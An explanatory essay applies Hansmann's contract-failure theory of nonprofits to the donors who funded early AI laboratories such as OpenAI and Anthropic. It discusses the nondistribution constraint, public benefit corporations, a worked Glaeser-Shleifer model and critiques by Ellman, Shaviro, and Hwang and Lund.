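# Contract-failure theory and the philanthropic funding of early AI labs

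## Contract failure, nonprofits and the first funders of AI labs

Contract-failure theory is an economic explanation of why nonprofit organizations exist. It concerns people who pay for something they cannot check, and the first funders of artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories were in that position to an unusual degree. Suppose a donor gives several million dollars to a laboratory that promises to make AI benefit humanity. The gift is pooled with other people's money and spent on salaries, computers and rent. Some years later, the donor can see the papers the laboratory has published and the systems it has built, but cannot easily tell whether the gift did any good. The intended beneficiaries include everyone alive and people not yet born, and much of the benefit, if there is any, consists of accidents that never happened. Nobody can rerun those years without the gift to see what difference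 it made.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out the theory in a 1980 Yale Law Journal article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, which is among the most cited law review articles. He proposed that people who cannot check what their money buys have reason to prefer a nonprofit, because those who run one may not keep its profits and so gain less by skimping on quality. The law professors Hwang and Lund still start from his theory in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, although they think it explains less than it once did.

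### When an ordinary contract is enough

In standard economic theory, profit-seeking firms supply goods in the right quantity and at the right price as long as certain conditions hold. Hansmann picked out three that concern the buyer. The buyer must be able to (1) compare firms' offerings and prices before paying, (2) reach a clear agreement with the chosen firm about what it will deliver, and (3) find out afterwards whether the firm kept the agreement, and get redress if it did not.

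A household that needs a new roof can usually collect a few quotes and sign a contract that names the tiles and the price. The first heavy rain will show whether the roof leaks, and if it does, the household can withhold the last payment or sue. Even a roofer who cares only about money will therefore build a sound roof, because bad work would cost them money.

Contract failure occurs when buyers or donors cannot compare, specify or verify what a producer delivers, so an ordinary contract does not protect them. The name is a little misleading, because contract failure can occur even when nobody has broken a contract and the producer has done excellent work. Poor work would have looked much the same to the buyer or donor. Any one of these problems can be enough. A buyer who compares producers carefully and signs a precise agreement still has little protection if they can never learn whether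 the producer kept it.

The donor to an AI laboratory has difficulty with each of these conditions. Before giving, the donor can compare the promises of a handful of laboratories but hardly their results. "Benefit humanity" is too vague a specification, since two honest people can disagree about whether a given decision fits it. Checking whether the laboratory kept its promise is harder still, for the reasons already given. Any reassurance, meaning a justified belief that the gift will serve its stated purpose even though the donor cannot check, therefore has to come from something other than the terms of the deal. Hansmann proposed that it could come from the legal form of the organization that receives the money.

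### Nonprofits and their patrons

Hansmann defined a nonprofit as an organization that may not distribute its net earnings to the people who control it, such as its directors, officers or members. He called this rule the nondistribution constraint. A nonprofit may still earn a profit. For example, a nonprofit hospital that takes in ten million dollars more than it spends may use the money to build a new wing or keep it in reserve. It may also pay its surgeons and chief executive reasonable salaries, but it may not divide the ten million among its trustees.

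A nonprofit therefore has no shareholders, since a share is partly a claim on distributed profits. Without them, it cannot raise capital by selling shares, and it has no owners with money at stake to oversee its managers. Hwang and Lund describe the worry that managers without this oversight will run the organization inefficiently or for their own comfort. Directors' legal duties partly substitute for it. Directors owe a nonprofit the same care and loyalty that company directors owe a company, as well as obedience to its mission.

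People also use "nonprofit" to mean an organization that is exempt from income tax. An organization can have that exemption without being incorporated as a nonprofit, and vice versa. The nondistribution constraint is the feature that matters for contract-failure theory.

Hansmann called those who supply a nonprofit's income its patrons, and he classified nonprofits by the kind of patron they mainly depend on. A donative nonprofit gets most of its income from gifts and grants, and Hansmann's example is the Salvation Army. A commercial nonprofit gets most of its income from what it sells, as most nonprofit hospitals do. The distinction is one of degree, since the Salvation Army also sells second-hand clothes and hospitals also accept gifts from rich patients. An organization can move along this scale over time, and the people who rely on its nonprofit form may then change from donors to customers.

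A donor may attach conditions to a gift, and may gain some influence or gratitude, but gets no share of what the organization later earns. An investor who buys shares in a company gets a claim on its distributed profits, usually some votes, and shares to sell if the company prospers. Investors who want only a financial return can judge the result fairly easily from the share price. But some investors also want the company to do good in the world, which the share price doesn't measure, so they have much the same difficulty as donors in judging the result.

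### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between a nonprofit and an ordinary company: it is for-profit, but its directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. Both laboratories discussed below now use this form for their business. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, lists what Delaware law requires the company to balance: the financial interests of its stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the particular public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

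Unlike a nonprofit, a PBC may distribute profits. This is the most important difference here, and the word "benefit" in the name can obscure it. The duty to balance also leaves directors a good deal of room. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes the form as giving the company's board "legal latitude" in weighing different interests. A public benefit is also likely to be much harder to measure than profit, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Outsiders have less paperwork to read as well, because a PBC does not have to file the yearly public documents that the US tax authority requires of nonprofits, as the software developer Willison (2026) notes.

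It is unclear how much the public benefit corporation (PBC) form adds to an ordinary company. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, points out that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may already spend money on safety if they can plausibly present it as good for shareholders in the long run, and that courts rarely second-guess them. If Weiss is right, the PBC form gives directors some extra freedom to put the mission first, but gives funders little assurance that directors will use it.

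### OpenAI and Anthropic

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. According to the court order reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), they wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and they agreed that OpenAI would not exist for the "private gain of any person". It began as a donative nonprofit, meaning one funded by gifts, and Musk was among the largest donors. By 2017 the founders feared that their goal would take more capital than donations could supply. In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit subsidiary, in which investors and staff could receive returns up to a limit. In 2025 the business was restructured again, as a public benefit corporation. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls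 it, as *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) acknowledges while criticizing the arrangement. The Foundation holds a 26 percent stake in the company, according to Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026).

Former OpenAI employees concerned about AI safety founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation and has never been a nonprofit. Its first certificate of incorporation, which Willison quotes, committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Its first large funders, some of them effective altruists, received shares in a business that might become very valuable, whereas people who gave money to OpenAI in 2016 received nothing comparable that they could sell. CBS News'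 *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and that its value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct giving and careers to where they do the most good. Several of its funders treat the risks of advanced AI as a priority, so they became interested in AI laboratories before most people had heard of any.

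Hwang and Lund count Anthropic as a "nonprofit enterprise", alongside the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture company IKEA, because a trust with a public purpose has a controlling role. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company and generally have the power to elect a majority of its board. The label refers to control, but Anthropic has shareholders and may pay them, so it is a for-profit company in the sense that matters more to a funder who worries about where the profits go.

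### From customers to donors

These histories raise two questions. Did the nondistribution constraint reassure the donors whose gifts launched OpenAI? And if such a constraint is worth having, why did effective altruists, who took the dangers of AI more seriously than most investors, buy shares in a company without one?

Existing scholarship does not answer either question directly because it applies contract-failure theory mainly to customers. Hwang and Lund discuss both laboratories, but they focus on organizations that earn most of their revenue from sales and set aside donation-funded charities. Their summary of Hansmann in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes consumers as the ones assured that a business will not cut corners. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (American Business Law Journal, 2026) rejects the theory, but also treats it as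 a claim about consumers who cannot judge the quality of a product. Weiss compares the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic at length, but mainly to decide whether regulators should encourage or protect them.

Applying the theory to the donors of AI laboratories is therefore largely an inference and needs an argument. There is a precedent in Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982), which appeared two years after Hansmann's article. Ellman objected that Hansmann had conflated donors with customers. He held that nonprofits built around their customers solve a different problem, and that contract failure becomes a useful idea once it is limited to donors.

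The AI industry gives some support to this view. A person who pays for a chatbot can put the same question to a rival product, compare the answers, and cancel at the end of the month. The customer may know nothing about how safely the company trains its models, but can judge a good part of what the subscription buys. The donor who paid for "benefit to humanity" has no equivalent test. By Hansmann's three conditions, then, the donor seems to be the harder case and to need the nonprofit form more.

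Still, the people who funded these laboratories were not typical donors. A member of the public who sends fifty dollars to a relief charity knows only what the charity chooses to publish. Musk helped found OpenAI and co-chaired it with Altman. Someone so close to an organization can ask to see the accounts and talk to the researchers, and may trust particular colleagues without thinking much about the legal form. Donors also have other reasons to give to a nonprofit, such as the tax deduction. Their choice of a nonprofit therefore does not show that the ban on distributing profits persuaded them to give, and the case for applying Hansmann's theory to them depends on evidence of what they asked for and what the founders told them.

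## How a ban on distributing profits reassures a donor

To interpret what OpenAI's donors asked for, it helps to know what the nonprofit form can offer a donor. In Hansmann's account, the nondistribution constraint only reduces what the people in charge stand to gain by letting donors down. It gives donors no new information about the work they pay for and no way to get their money back.

### The motive and the ability to cheat

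Suppose a relief organization collects $100 from a donor and promises to spend $90 of it on food for a famine region, but spends only $60 on food. The donor lives thousands of miles away and never finds out. The families who eat the food do not know what the organization promised, so they do not complain.

In most markets, a seller who behaved like this would lose customers to an honest rival, but donors cannot leave a cheat they have not caught. Competition may even favor the cheat, who has $30 more to spend on advertising for new donors.

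The owner of an ordinary company can take the spare $30 home. A nonprofit's director can skimp on the food in the same way, and the donor is no more likely to notice. But the $30 has to stay inside the organization, so the director has much less motive to cheat.

Hansmann saw the constraint as a second, broader contract that backs up the weak one between the donor and the organization. A donor will find it hard to police a promise of $90 worth of food. The promise to keep all earnings inside the organization is less specific, but someone with access to the accounts can check it by looking for payments to insiders. Whether anyone looks depends on legal enforcement, which the donor often can't control.

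### When the giver and the recipient never meet

One of Hansmann's main examples was CARE, a charity that sends food and other aid to poor countries. Its donors are in a sense customers who buy food for strangers, and a company could in principle sell the same service. People who buy their own groceries notice if the bag is half empty, but CARE's donors will probably never meet the people who receive the food. A profit-seeking owner could therefore send less than promised, or nothing at all, for years without the donors finding out.

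Separating the payer from the recipient does not always cause contract failure, and Hansmann's counterexample was the florist. People often pay a florist to deliver flowers in another city and never see the bouquet, yet florists are ordinary profit-seeking businesses. The giver has chosen a particular recipient, usually a friend or relative, whose thanks or silence can suggest whether something went wrong. A florist who sends wilted flowers can therefore expect a complaint.

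Vouchers also allow profit-seeking firms to serve givers well. Someone who wants poor families to eat better can give them food vouchers to spend at any shop they like. Even a shopkeeper who cares only about money then has a reason to sell them good food, because the families can check its quality, which the giver cannot do, and will take their next voucher elsewhere if the bread is stale.

Both arrangements need a recipient who can judge the goods and then report back or switch to another provider. A donor to an AI laboratory has no such recipient, because people cannot report on accidents that never happened.

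### When the donor cannot tell whether an extra dollar helped

Listener-supported radio, another of Hansmann's examples, raises a different problem. Donors can hear whether a station's programs are any good, but they can't tell whether their own gifts made a difference. Suppose a station costs $1 million a year to run and has already raised that much when another listener sends $50. The programs sound the same as they would have without the gift. If the station has an owner, the owner can keep the $50 and go on appealing for gifts long after the station has covered its costs.

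An ordinary sale does not have this problem, because a customer who pays $50 for a radio gets a radio they would not otherwise have had. A broadcast reaches everyone in range whether or not they have paid, so nobody can buy an extra $50 worth of it for themselves. The nondistribution constraint gives listeners who are willing to give some assurance that any money beyond the station's current costs will go into programs, equipment or reserves. It does not make the other listeners generous, and many will still listen for free.

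Donors to an AI laboratory can face the problems of both CARE's donors and the radio station's donors at once. The laboratory's papers, like the station's broadcasts, do not show whether it needed the last million dollars.

Hansmann (1981) stressed in *Consumer Perceptions of Nonprofit Enterprise*, a reply to a critic, that contract failure is much weaker for people who buy things for themselves than for donors. Roughly five out of six private nursing homes in the United States were then for-profit. He took this to mean that most of their customers felt able to choose by comparing prices and whatever they could see of the service. He also suspected that some of the nonprofit homes had taken that form for the sake of their donors, and he presumed that only donors cared whether the New Haven Symphony was a nonprofit.

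In a more recent criticism on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Hwang and Lund, who call contract failure the leading economic theory of nonprofits, point out that consumers now have far more information, such as university rankings, than they did in Hansmann's classic examples. A ranking may help a student choose a university, but it is much less useful to a donor who wants to know whether the university would have built the new laboratory without the gift.

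### What the constraint costs and where it leaks

A ban on distributing profits removes the reward for cheating, but also much of the reward for thrift. If the director of a relief charity finds a way to buy the same food for $200,000 less, nobody can personally keep the savings, so the director has less reason to look for them. This is one reason Hansmann expected nonprofits to be less efficient than companies. In his 1981 reply, he wrote that one has to weigh such inefficiencies against the protection the ban gives in each particular service.

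A donor who cannot check the work may do better with a nonprofit that wastes ten cents of every dollar than with an efficient company whose owner might keep fifty. If the donor could check, a company would often be the better choice.

Hansmann also recognized that the people who control a nonprofit can take its profits in other forms, by raising their own salaries or by taking perquisites such as comfort and prestige. The law allows only reasonable salaries, but it is hard to say what is reasonable for a researcher whom several rich companies are trying to hire.

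Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, argued that weak governance will often lead nonprofits to evolve into something like workers' cooperatives. He saw significant signs that elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and the church. All four still performed their basic missions reasonably well, which he attributed mainly to competition in outside markets. A laboratory that relies on gifts and sells nothing may face less of that competition, although it still has to compete for donors and staff.

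A donor should not expect every dollar to reach the cause, because managers can still spend some of the money on perks such as carpets and conference travel. But people can enjoy only so much of these, and most would rather have the cash, so a ban on distributing profits can do some good even if managers partly get around it.

### A surplus that nobody owns

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) came to a similar view of donors by thinking about owners. Shareholders hold a residual claim, which is a right to whatever is left after the organization has paid everyone else, so a gift to the organization adds to what they can claim.

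Suppose a company spends $5 million a year on a research program, and a donor gives it $1 million for that program. The managers could spend the donor's million on research as promised and still cut the company's own contribution to $4 million. The program would be no bigger, and the shareholders would be $1 million better off. The donor could ask for a contract that limits how much the shareholders receive, but Fama and Jensen thought such contracts were unlikely to reassure donors. In a nonprofit nobody holds a residual claim, so this particular conflict does not arise.

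Even with the ban, staff and managers can divert gifts to themselves. If a public company does badly, an outsider can buy up its shares and dismiss its managers, but nobody can buy up a nonprofit. Fama and Jensen therefore thought that donors also needed the protection of a suitable board. They observed that nonprofit boards generally have few if any insiders as voting members, and that most board members are substantial donors who serve without pay. Board members who keep giving their own money have a reason to watch how the staff spend it, which gives other donors some reassurance. Musk was in roughly this position as a donor to OpenAI and its co-chair.

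The only exception they knew of was the Roman Catholic Church, which depends on donations but has no board of important donors with real power. They suggested that the clergy's vows partly substitute for such a board, since a priest without a family has fewer reasons to want the donors' money.

On this account, small donors rely on the large donors as well as on the ban on distributing profits. A board whose members have stopped giving, or have come to depend on the managers, would protect small donors less, even if the organization's legal form had not changed.

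### A model of the founder's choice

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned Hansmann's argument into a short mathematical model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. They argued that even a selfish founder may give up the right to take profits, because people will pay more to a founder who has given it up.

In the model, the founder first chooses between a for-profit and a nonprofit. Buyers then pay, and the founder decides afterwards how good the work will be. Buyers cannot sue over poor quality because a court cannot verify it.

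This differs slightly from Hansmann's account, since the buyers may know that the work is poor and still be unable to prove it. The difference matters for a donor like Musk. Someone who attends board meetings may know a great deal about a laboratory, but would still find it hard to prove to a judge that the laboratory had done too little for humanity. Even a well-informed donor therefore needs some other protection.

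The basic model is about customers. But Glaeser and Shleifer treat donors who pay for a particular project as a kind of customer, so it applies to them too. It uses the following quantities:

- q is the quality that the founder delivers, and q* is the quality that the founder ought to deliver.
- c(q) is the cost of producing that quality. Each further improvement costs more than the last.
- b is the personal cost to the founder of each unit by which q falls short of q*. It may be a guilty conscience or a damaged reputation.
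- d is what a dollar of surplus is worth to the founder of a nonprofit, who can enjoy it only as perquisites. It is less than 1.

Once a for-profit founder has received the payment P, the founder's payoff is P − c(q) − b(q* − q). Raising quality slightly costs the founder c'(q) per unit of quality and reduces the loss from guilt or damaged reputation by b per unit. The founder therefore raises quality until c'(q) = b.

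A nonprofit founder's payoff is d[P − c(q)] − b(q* − q). Spending an extra dollar on quality reduces the founder's enjoyment by only d dollars' worth, so the founder raises quality until d·c'(q) = b, or c'(q) = b/d. Since d is less than 1, b/d is greater than b, and the nonprofit delivers higher quality than a for-profit would.

The value of b is the same in both cases, so the nonprofit founder is no more conscientious than the for-profit one. Under the constraint, the founder gives up less by acting on whatever conscience they have. If the founder had no scruples and no reputation to lose, b would be zero and both kinds of organization would deliver the same minimal quality. A donor therefore still has reason to care who the founders are.

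Glaeser and Shleifer give no numerical example, so these numbers are invented, with money in millions of dollars. Let c(q) = q²/2, which makes the marginal cost equal to q. Let b = 1 and q* = 3. Buyers will pay 10 for quality of 3, and 4 less for each unit of quality they expect to be missing, so P = 10 − 4(q* − q). They correctly predict what each founder will do.

| | For-profit | Nonprofit, d = 0.5 | Nonprofit, d = 0.8 |
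|---|---|---|---|
| Quality delivered | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Payment | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Cost of production | 0.5 | 2 | 0.781 |
| Surplus | 1.5 | 4 | 2.219 |
| Worth of the surplus to the founder | 1.5 | 2 | 1.775 |
| Personal cost of falling short | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Founder's net result | −0.5 | 1 | 0.025 |

The for-profit founder would like to promise better work and charge more for it, but nobody would believe the promise. This founder would net −0.5 and so would do better not to start. The nonprofit founder in the middle column loses half the value of every dollar of surplus, but still does better because buyers pay three times as much.

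In the last column, the founder has found better ways to enjoy the surplus, perhaps through a higher salary or contracts with a friendly supplier, so each dollar of it is worth 80 cents to the founder instead of 50. This strengthens the temptation to skimp, and quality falls to 1.25. Buyers foresee this and pay only 3, so the founder's gain almost disappears.

This organization is still a nonprofit and may never have paid a dividend, but its donors have much less reassurance than they would if d were 0.5. If d rose to 1, the organization would behave exactly like the company. A donor should therefore consider how easily insiders can turn a surplus into personal wealth, as well as the organization's legal form.

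Some arrangements lower d instead. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that this may be why religious bodies that restrict their members' consumption run so many schools and hospitals. They also suggest that donors may be the ideal board members, since donors have an interest in keeping perquisites low.

### When a founder would rather have a company

The nonprofit form does not always suit the founder. In the example, buyers take 4 off the price for each unit of missing quality. If they cared less and took off only 2, a for-profit founder would net 3.5 and a nonprofit founder with d = 0.5 would net 2. The two forms are equally attractive when buyers take off 3. (The paper's formal proposition has this the wrong way round, but its proof and discussion agree with the example.)

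High profits also make the nonprofit form less attractive. If buyers still took off 4 but would pay 20 instead of 10 for full quality, the for-profit founder would net 9.5 and the nonprofit founder 6. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. This suggests that founders of research organizations who expect only modest revenue may be happy to give up the profits, and then regret it when they find they have something lucrative to sell.

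Buyers also do not need the nonprofit form where something else protects them. Few people can judge a diamond, yet jewelers do not organize as nonprofits, partly because the Gemological Institute of America can certify the stones. The institute is a nonprofit, presumably so that buyers will trust its certificates. In other markets, reputation and competition can protect buyers.

Once donors have given money, they cannot take it back or switch to another supplier. Glaeser and Shleifer think the nonprofit form might therefore be essential for donations. They suggest this helps explain why hospitals and universities, which rely on gifts, are often nonprofits, while doctors' practices and vocational schools are not.

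### Gifts without conditions

Many donors give to an organization and let it decide how to spend the money. To cover such gifts, Glaeser and Shleifer add a donor who gives before the founder decides on quality and who wants only better work. If the organization is a for-profit company, the gift has no effect on the work, because the founder still chooses the quality at which c'(q) = b and keeps the money.

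In a nonprofit the gift does have an effect, because people get tired of perquisites. Once the offices are comfortable, another dollar of comfort is worth little to the founder, who would rather spend it on the work and have a clearer conscience. In this version of the model, d falls as the organization gets richer instead of staying fixed, so quality rises with the size of the gift.

In another invented example, the costs and the conscience are the same, but the organization sells nothing and the founder values perquisites at the square root of what they cost. A nonprofit that receives 3 delivers quality of 2, at a cost of 2, and spends the remaining 1 on perquisites. If it receives 6.75, it delivers quality of 3, at a cost of 4.5, and spends the remaining 2.25 on perquisites. A company would deliver quality of 1 in both cases, at a cost of 0.5, and its owner would keep the rest.

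This imaginary nonprofit spends a third of each gift on perquisites and two thirds on the work. The company does no more work for the larger gift than for the smaller one. Glaeser and Shleifer admit that their result for companies is a little too strong, because a sufficiently rich owner might get tired of money as well, but they assume that this happens much more slowly.

In the same model, donations fall by a dollar for every extra dollar the organization gets from elsewhere, because donors expect their gifts to make less difference to an organization that is already well funded. Glaeser and Shleifer think this may be why American state universities have traditionally raised less from donors than private ones. By the same logic, a donor might stop giving to a laboratory that had begun to earn money from its products, even if it had kept every promise.

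The tax deduction is a rival explanation for why donors choose nonprofits. Glaeser and Shleifer doubt that it is the main one, partly because 55 percent of American contributors in 1994 came from households with incomes below $40,000, and most donors gain little from the deduction. But half of the money came from households with incomes above $100,000. The deduction is worth more to these households, and the major donors to an AI laboratory are likely to be far richer still, so tax is harder to rule out as a reason for their choice.

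### When the founder can convert

The ban reassures a donor only if the founder cannot change the rules after the money arrives. Glaeser and Shleifer say explicitly that the nonprofit form is a valuable commitment only if the founder cannot collect the money, convert the organization into a company and keep the profits.

Suppose that the nonprofit founder with d = 0.5 has collected 6 from buyers who expect quality of 2, and can now turn the organization into a company for free. The founder would do better to convert, deliver quality of 1 at a cost of 0.5, and keep 5.5. After the personal cost of 2, the founder would net 3.5, compared with 1 for keeping the nonprofit as it was. If buyers knew that a free conversion was possible, they would expect this and pay only 2, as they would to any company, so the nonprofit form would no longer reassure them.

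Writing in 2001, Glaeser and Shleifer thought that American law made a nonprofit's commitment not to distribute profits "pretty credible". Nonprofit hospitals did convert to for-profit companies, but the terms restricted what the new company could do with the profits, though they accepted that there were some abuses. A donor to a new research laboratory has to judge how well such restrictions will hold many years later, before anyone knows whether there will be any profits.

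## Whether nonprofit status is good evidence of trustworthiness

Even if the legal restrictions do stop founders from converting a nonprofit and keeping the profits, it could still be a mistake to trust an organization because it is a nonprofit. Nonprofit status might be good evidence of honest conduct because it restrains the people in charge, as Hansmann argued, or because dishonest people avoid it, leaving founders who are more honest than average. Critics have attacked both ideas, mostly with customers in mind. Some of their objections are weaker for donors, and a few are stronger.

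### What donors and customers cannot see

In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, Ellman objects to treating donors and customers alike because they have trouble checking different things. A parent who pays for a nursery place knows that the child has received it, but may not be able to tell whether the care is good. A donor to CARE can see that it feeds people, but not whether the gift fed anyone extra. Ellman called the parent's problem monitoring quality and the donor's problem monitoring marginal impact. Someone who gives to a free health clinic has both problems.

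Earmarking a gift helps less than donors may hope, even at a nonprofit. A university that receives money for student aid may move its own aid money into research the donor finds useless, and the nondistribution constraint does not forbid this.

Small donors to an AI laboratory have the problem of marginal impact, but Ellman added in a footnote that very large donors may escape it. A donor whose gift pays for an entire building can be fairly confident that the building would not otherwise exist. Someone who supplies much of a new laboratory's first budget is in a similar position, because without the money the laboratory would have been much smaller or would never have opened. This donor still cannot judge whether the work is good for humanity, which is a problem of quality, like the parent's.

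The difference matters because Ellman proposed different remedies. For donors, he defended a ban on dividends and fairly strict rules against insiders' deals with the organization. For customers, he preferred organizations that the customers control, such as a social club whose members elect the board. By this reasoning, a founding donor of an AI laboratory needed a say in running it more than they needed a ban on dividends. Hwang and Lund think the customer-control part of his theory has limited empirical support, so it is a weak basis for conclusions, but it does suggest why a large donor might want a board seat.

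### When the permitted uses include the worst ones

According to Ellman, the ban and its supporting rules would fully solve a donor's problem if the donor doesn't mind which permitted use the money goes to, prefers every permitted use to every forbidden one, and can see that the organization obeys the rules.

Few donors meet condition (a). Ellman, drawing on the economist Estelle James, thought the rules could still help the others if they met condition (b). Managers who may not pocket a gift have to produce something with it. They may produce the wrong thing, but James considered that better than no increase in output.

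In his own mild example of a failure of condition (b), a university director who runs an office-supply business offers to sell paper to the university at wholesale cost. Traditional trust law would forbid the sale, although the donors would presumably welcome it.

An AI laboratory can fail the condition in a much more serious way. "AI that benefits humanity" covers research on safety, but arguably also covers building more powerful systems as fast as possible. Some donors believe that building such systems is dangerous, and they would rather a dishonest director kept their money than have a laboratory spend it that way. The nondistribution constraint prohibits the director from keeping the money but allows the laboratory to spend it on more powerful systems. This is an inference from Ellman's conditions, and it applies only to donors who think that some AI research does harm, as several of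 the funders in this history did.

Some donors also don't need the legal form, because they can write similar rules into a contract. Ellman observed that private foundations and government agencies often do this when they make grants. Hansmann had suggested a contract in which a broadcasting company's owners would promise to take no more than, say, 5 percent of its income. Small donors cannot bargain like this, and a charity could hardly keep a different set of promises for every dollar it receives. Ellman compared what nonprofit status does for these donors to the label "prime" on beef, which saves buyers from having to inspect the meat, but only if no seller may use it for lower grades.

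### Whether every manager would cheat

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* is a much more hostile criticism. It starts by arguing that comparing what a nonprofit manager gains by cheating with what a company's manager gains is a methodological mistake. According to the paper, each manager does whatever suits them best, and each wants more income, more leisure or both. Poor work costs less money and takes less effort, so both will cheat.

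Customers know the price of a service but may not know its quality. Suppose that good care in a nursing home costs $300 a day to provide, poor care costs $200, and families cannot tell them apart. A home that provides good care cannot charge more for it, because families have no reason to believe that its care is better. The price drops toward $200, and every home, nonprofit or not, ends up providing poor care.

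This second step does not carry over well to donors. The article assumes that providers cannot overcharge, but "benefit to humanity" has no market price that a donor could look up. A laboratory can therefore in effect overcharge a donor by asking for a million dollars that it does not need. Ellman identified this difficulty. Donors who expect poor work will probably give less, much as customers would pay less. But some founders will do good work on a small budget because they care about it, and no cheaper rival forces them to stop.

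The claim that both managers will cheat is harder to dismiss, although it does not follow from selfishness alone. The founders in Glaeser and Shleifer's model are also selfish, yet the nonprofit founder does better work. The article adds leisure as a motive, and a director who skimps to go home early gains just as much in a nonprofit as in a company.

In the earlier numerical example, good work required only money, and the nonprofit delivered quality of 2 while the company delivered 1. If half of what it required were instead the founder's own effort, the nonprofit would deliver only 1.33. If all of it were effort, both would deliver 1, and the ban would achieve nothing. An AI laboratory spends most of its budget on computers and other people's salaries, so the objection has less force there than in a small nursing home that the owner runs personally. It applies better to the board, because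 a director who doesn't read a long safety report saves the same amount of time at a nonprofit as at a company.

The article also denies that nonprofit status is a useful signal of honesty. A signal works only if dishonest people find it too expensive to copy. According to the article, adopting the nonprofit form costs untrustworthy, inefficient providers even less than it costs others, presumably because they would have made little profit anyway.

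This argument doesn't depend on prices, so it applies fully to donors. A laboratory with no product and no revenue gives up only a distant chance of profit when it becomes a nonprofit, and a founder who privately hopes to convert it later gives up even less. Dishonest people have used the nonprofit form. Vital City's *The Paradox of Nonprofit Trustworthiness* describes charities that spent donors' gifts on excessive payments to fundraising companies. A donor should therefore learn very little about a founder's character from the founder's choice to register a nonprofit. Hansmann's argument can still hold, since he relied on the ban on distributing profits to restrain whoever is in charge, honest or not.

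According to the article, some of a nonprofit's dealings are still trustworthy. An organization that pursues nonprofit purposes has to give away part of its resources, and it has less reason to cheat where it is giving. But customers usually cannot tell which dealings these are. Donors to a laboratory that sells nothing may not have this problem, because all of the laboratory's work is in a sense a gift. Once the laboratory sells a product, its donors have to work out which decisions serve the mission and which serve sales.

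Finally, the article argues that even if nonprofits are trustworthy, their trustworthiness does not explain why the sector exists, because the people who supply the services drive it more than the people who pay for them do. This may well be true, but a donor does not need to know why the sector exists to judge whether a gift is safe.

### Why there are no nonprofit garages

Almost thirty years before the article, Shaviro (1997) gave a good reply to the claim that everyone cheats. In *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status*, he asked why he knew of no nonprofit car repair shops. A driver who comes in for an oil change and is told that the engine needs $2,000 of work cannot judge whether the work is necessary and may never find out, which is a textbook case of contract failure.

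Hansmann had explained why garages are rarely nonprofit by arguing that when people buy things for their own use, contract failure is rarely bad enough to call for a remedy as crude as nonprofit status. Shaviro was not convinced, since patients are hardly better informed than drivers and yet many hospitals are nonprofits. He argued instead that when the profit motive is removed, the person paying wants to know what will motivate good work in its place. Public radio, scholarship and relief work have a plausible answer, because they attract people who care about the work and may accept lower pay to do it. Shaviro thought few mechanics feel that way about repairing cars, so drivers would suspect that a nonprofit garage was a scam, or would expect service as poor as that of New York's Department of Motor Vehicles.

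Shaviro noticed that staff can have the same problem as donors. Someone who takes a pay cut to serve a cause is making a kind of gift, and wants some assurance that an owner will not take it as profit. The nonprofit form can provide that assurance and so help the organization recruit the people who make it trustworthy.

This version of the theory fits OpenAI's early years fairly well. Hwang and Lund report that its mission drew leading researchers away from better-paying companies such as Facebook and Google. A donor who knew this had a reason to trust the laboratory beyond its legal form. That reason can weaken once a field becomes lucrative and attracts people who want to get rich, and nonprofit status is then weaker evidence of trustworthiness.

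Eggleston (2024), in *Nonprofits and the Scope of Government*, examines whether a government should provide a service such as health care itself or pay someone else to do it. She finds that a nonprofit can be the best choice when its mission credibly signals that it will keep to the spirit of the contract, and not just the letter, if something unexpected happens. The first donors to AI labs could foresee little of what would matter about AI, so they had good reason to want such a partner. But her result depends on the mission being credible, and registering as a nonprofit does not make it so.

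### Purpose in place of shareholders

Hwang and Lund object that nonprofits do well in markets where Hansmann's theory gives them no advantage, not that nonprofits cheat. A foundation owns 99.9 percent of Mahle, a German maker of car parts. A trust holds most of the votes in Hershey, the American chocolate company, but only a minority of the shares. Buyers can compare car parts and chocolate bars on their own. Hansmann had also explained why there were no nonprofit drug makers, and there are now several.

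These cases make the nonprofit form harder to interpret, though they don't show that the ban fails to protect donors, who have no reason to send money to a chocolate company. Part of the Hershey trust's stated purpose is to advance the founders' legacy, and Hwang and Lund mention other foundations whose founders wanted to keep control in the family. If people choose nonprofit control for many reasons, a donor cannot infer much from the choice.

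Some organizations do the work of a charity without a ban on distributing profits. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026), by Ofer Eldar, cites Compartamos and BancoSol, for-profit lenders that have greatly widened access to capital in developing countries. Eldar sees them as a challenge to the view that only the ban will make founders do good work. But borrowers know whether the loan arrived and what it cost, so these lenders have informed recipients, which an AI laboratory lacks.

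Hwang and Lund argue that a sincere purpose can help organizations succeed without shareholders to watch the managers, because it partly substitutes for that oversight. Managers can use the purpose to decide what to do when the mission and the profits conflict. Staff who believe in it work harder for less money and resist managers who abandon it.

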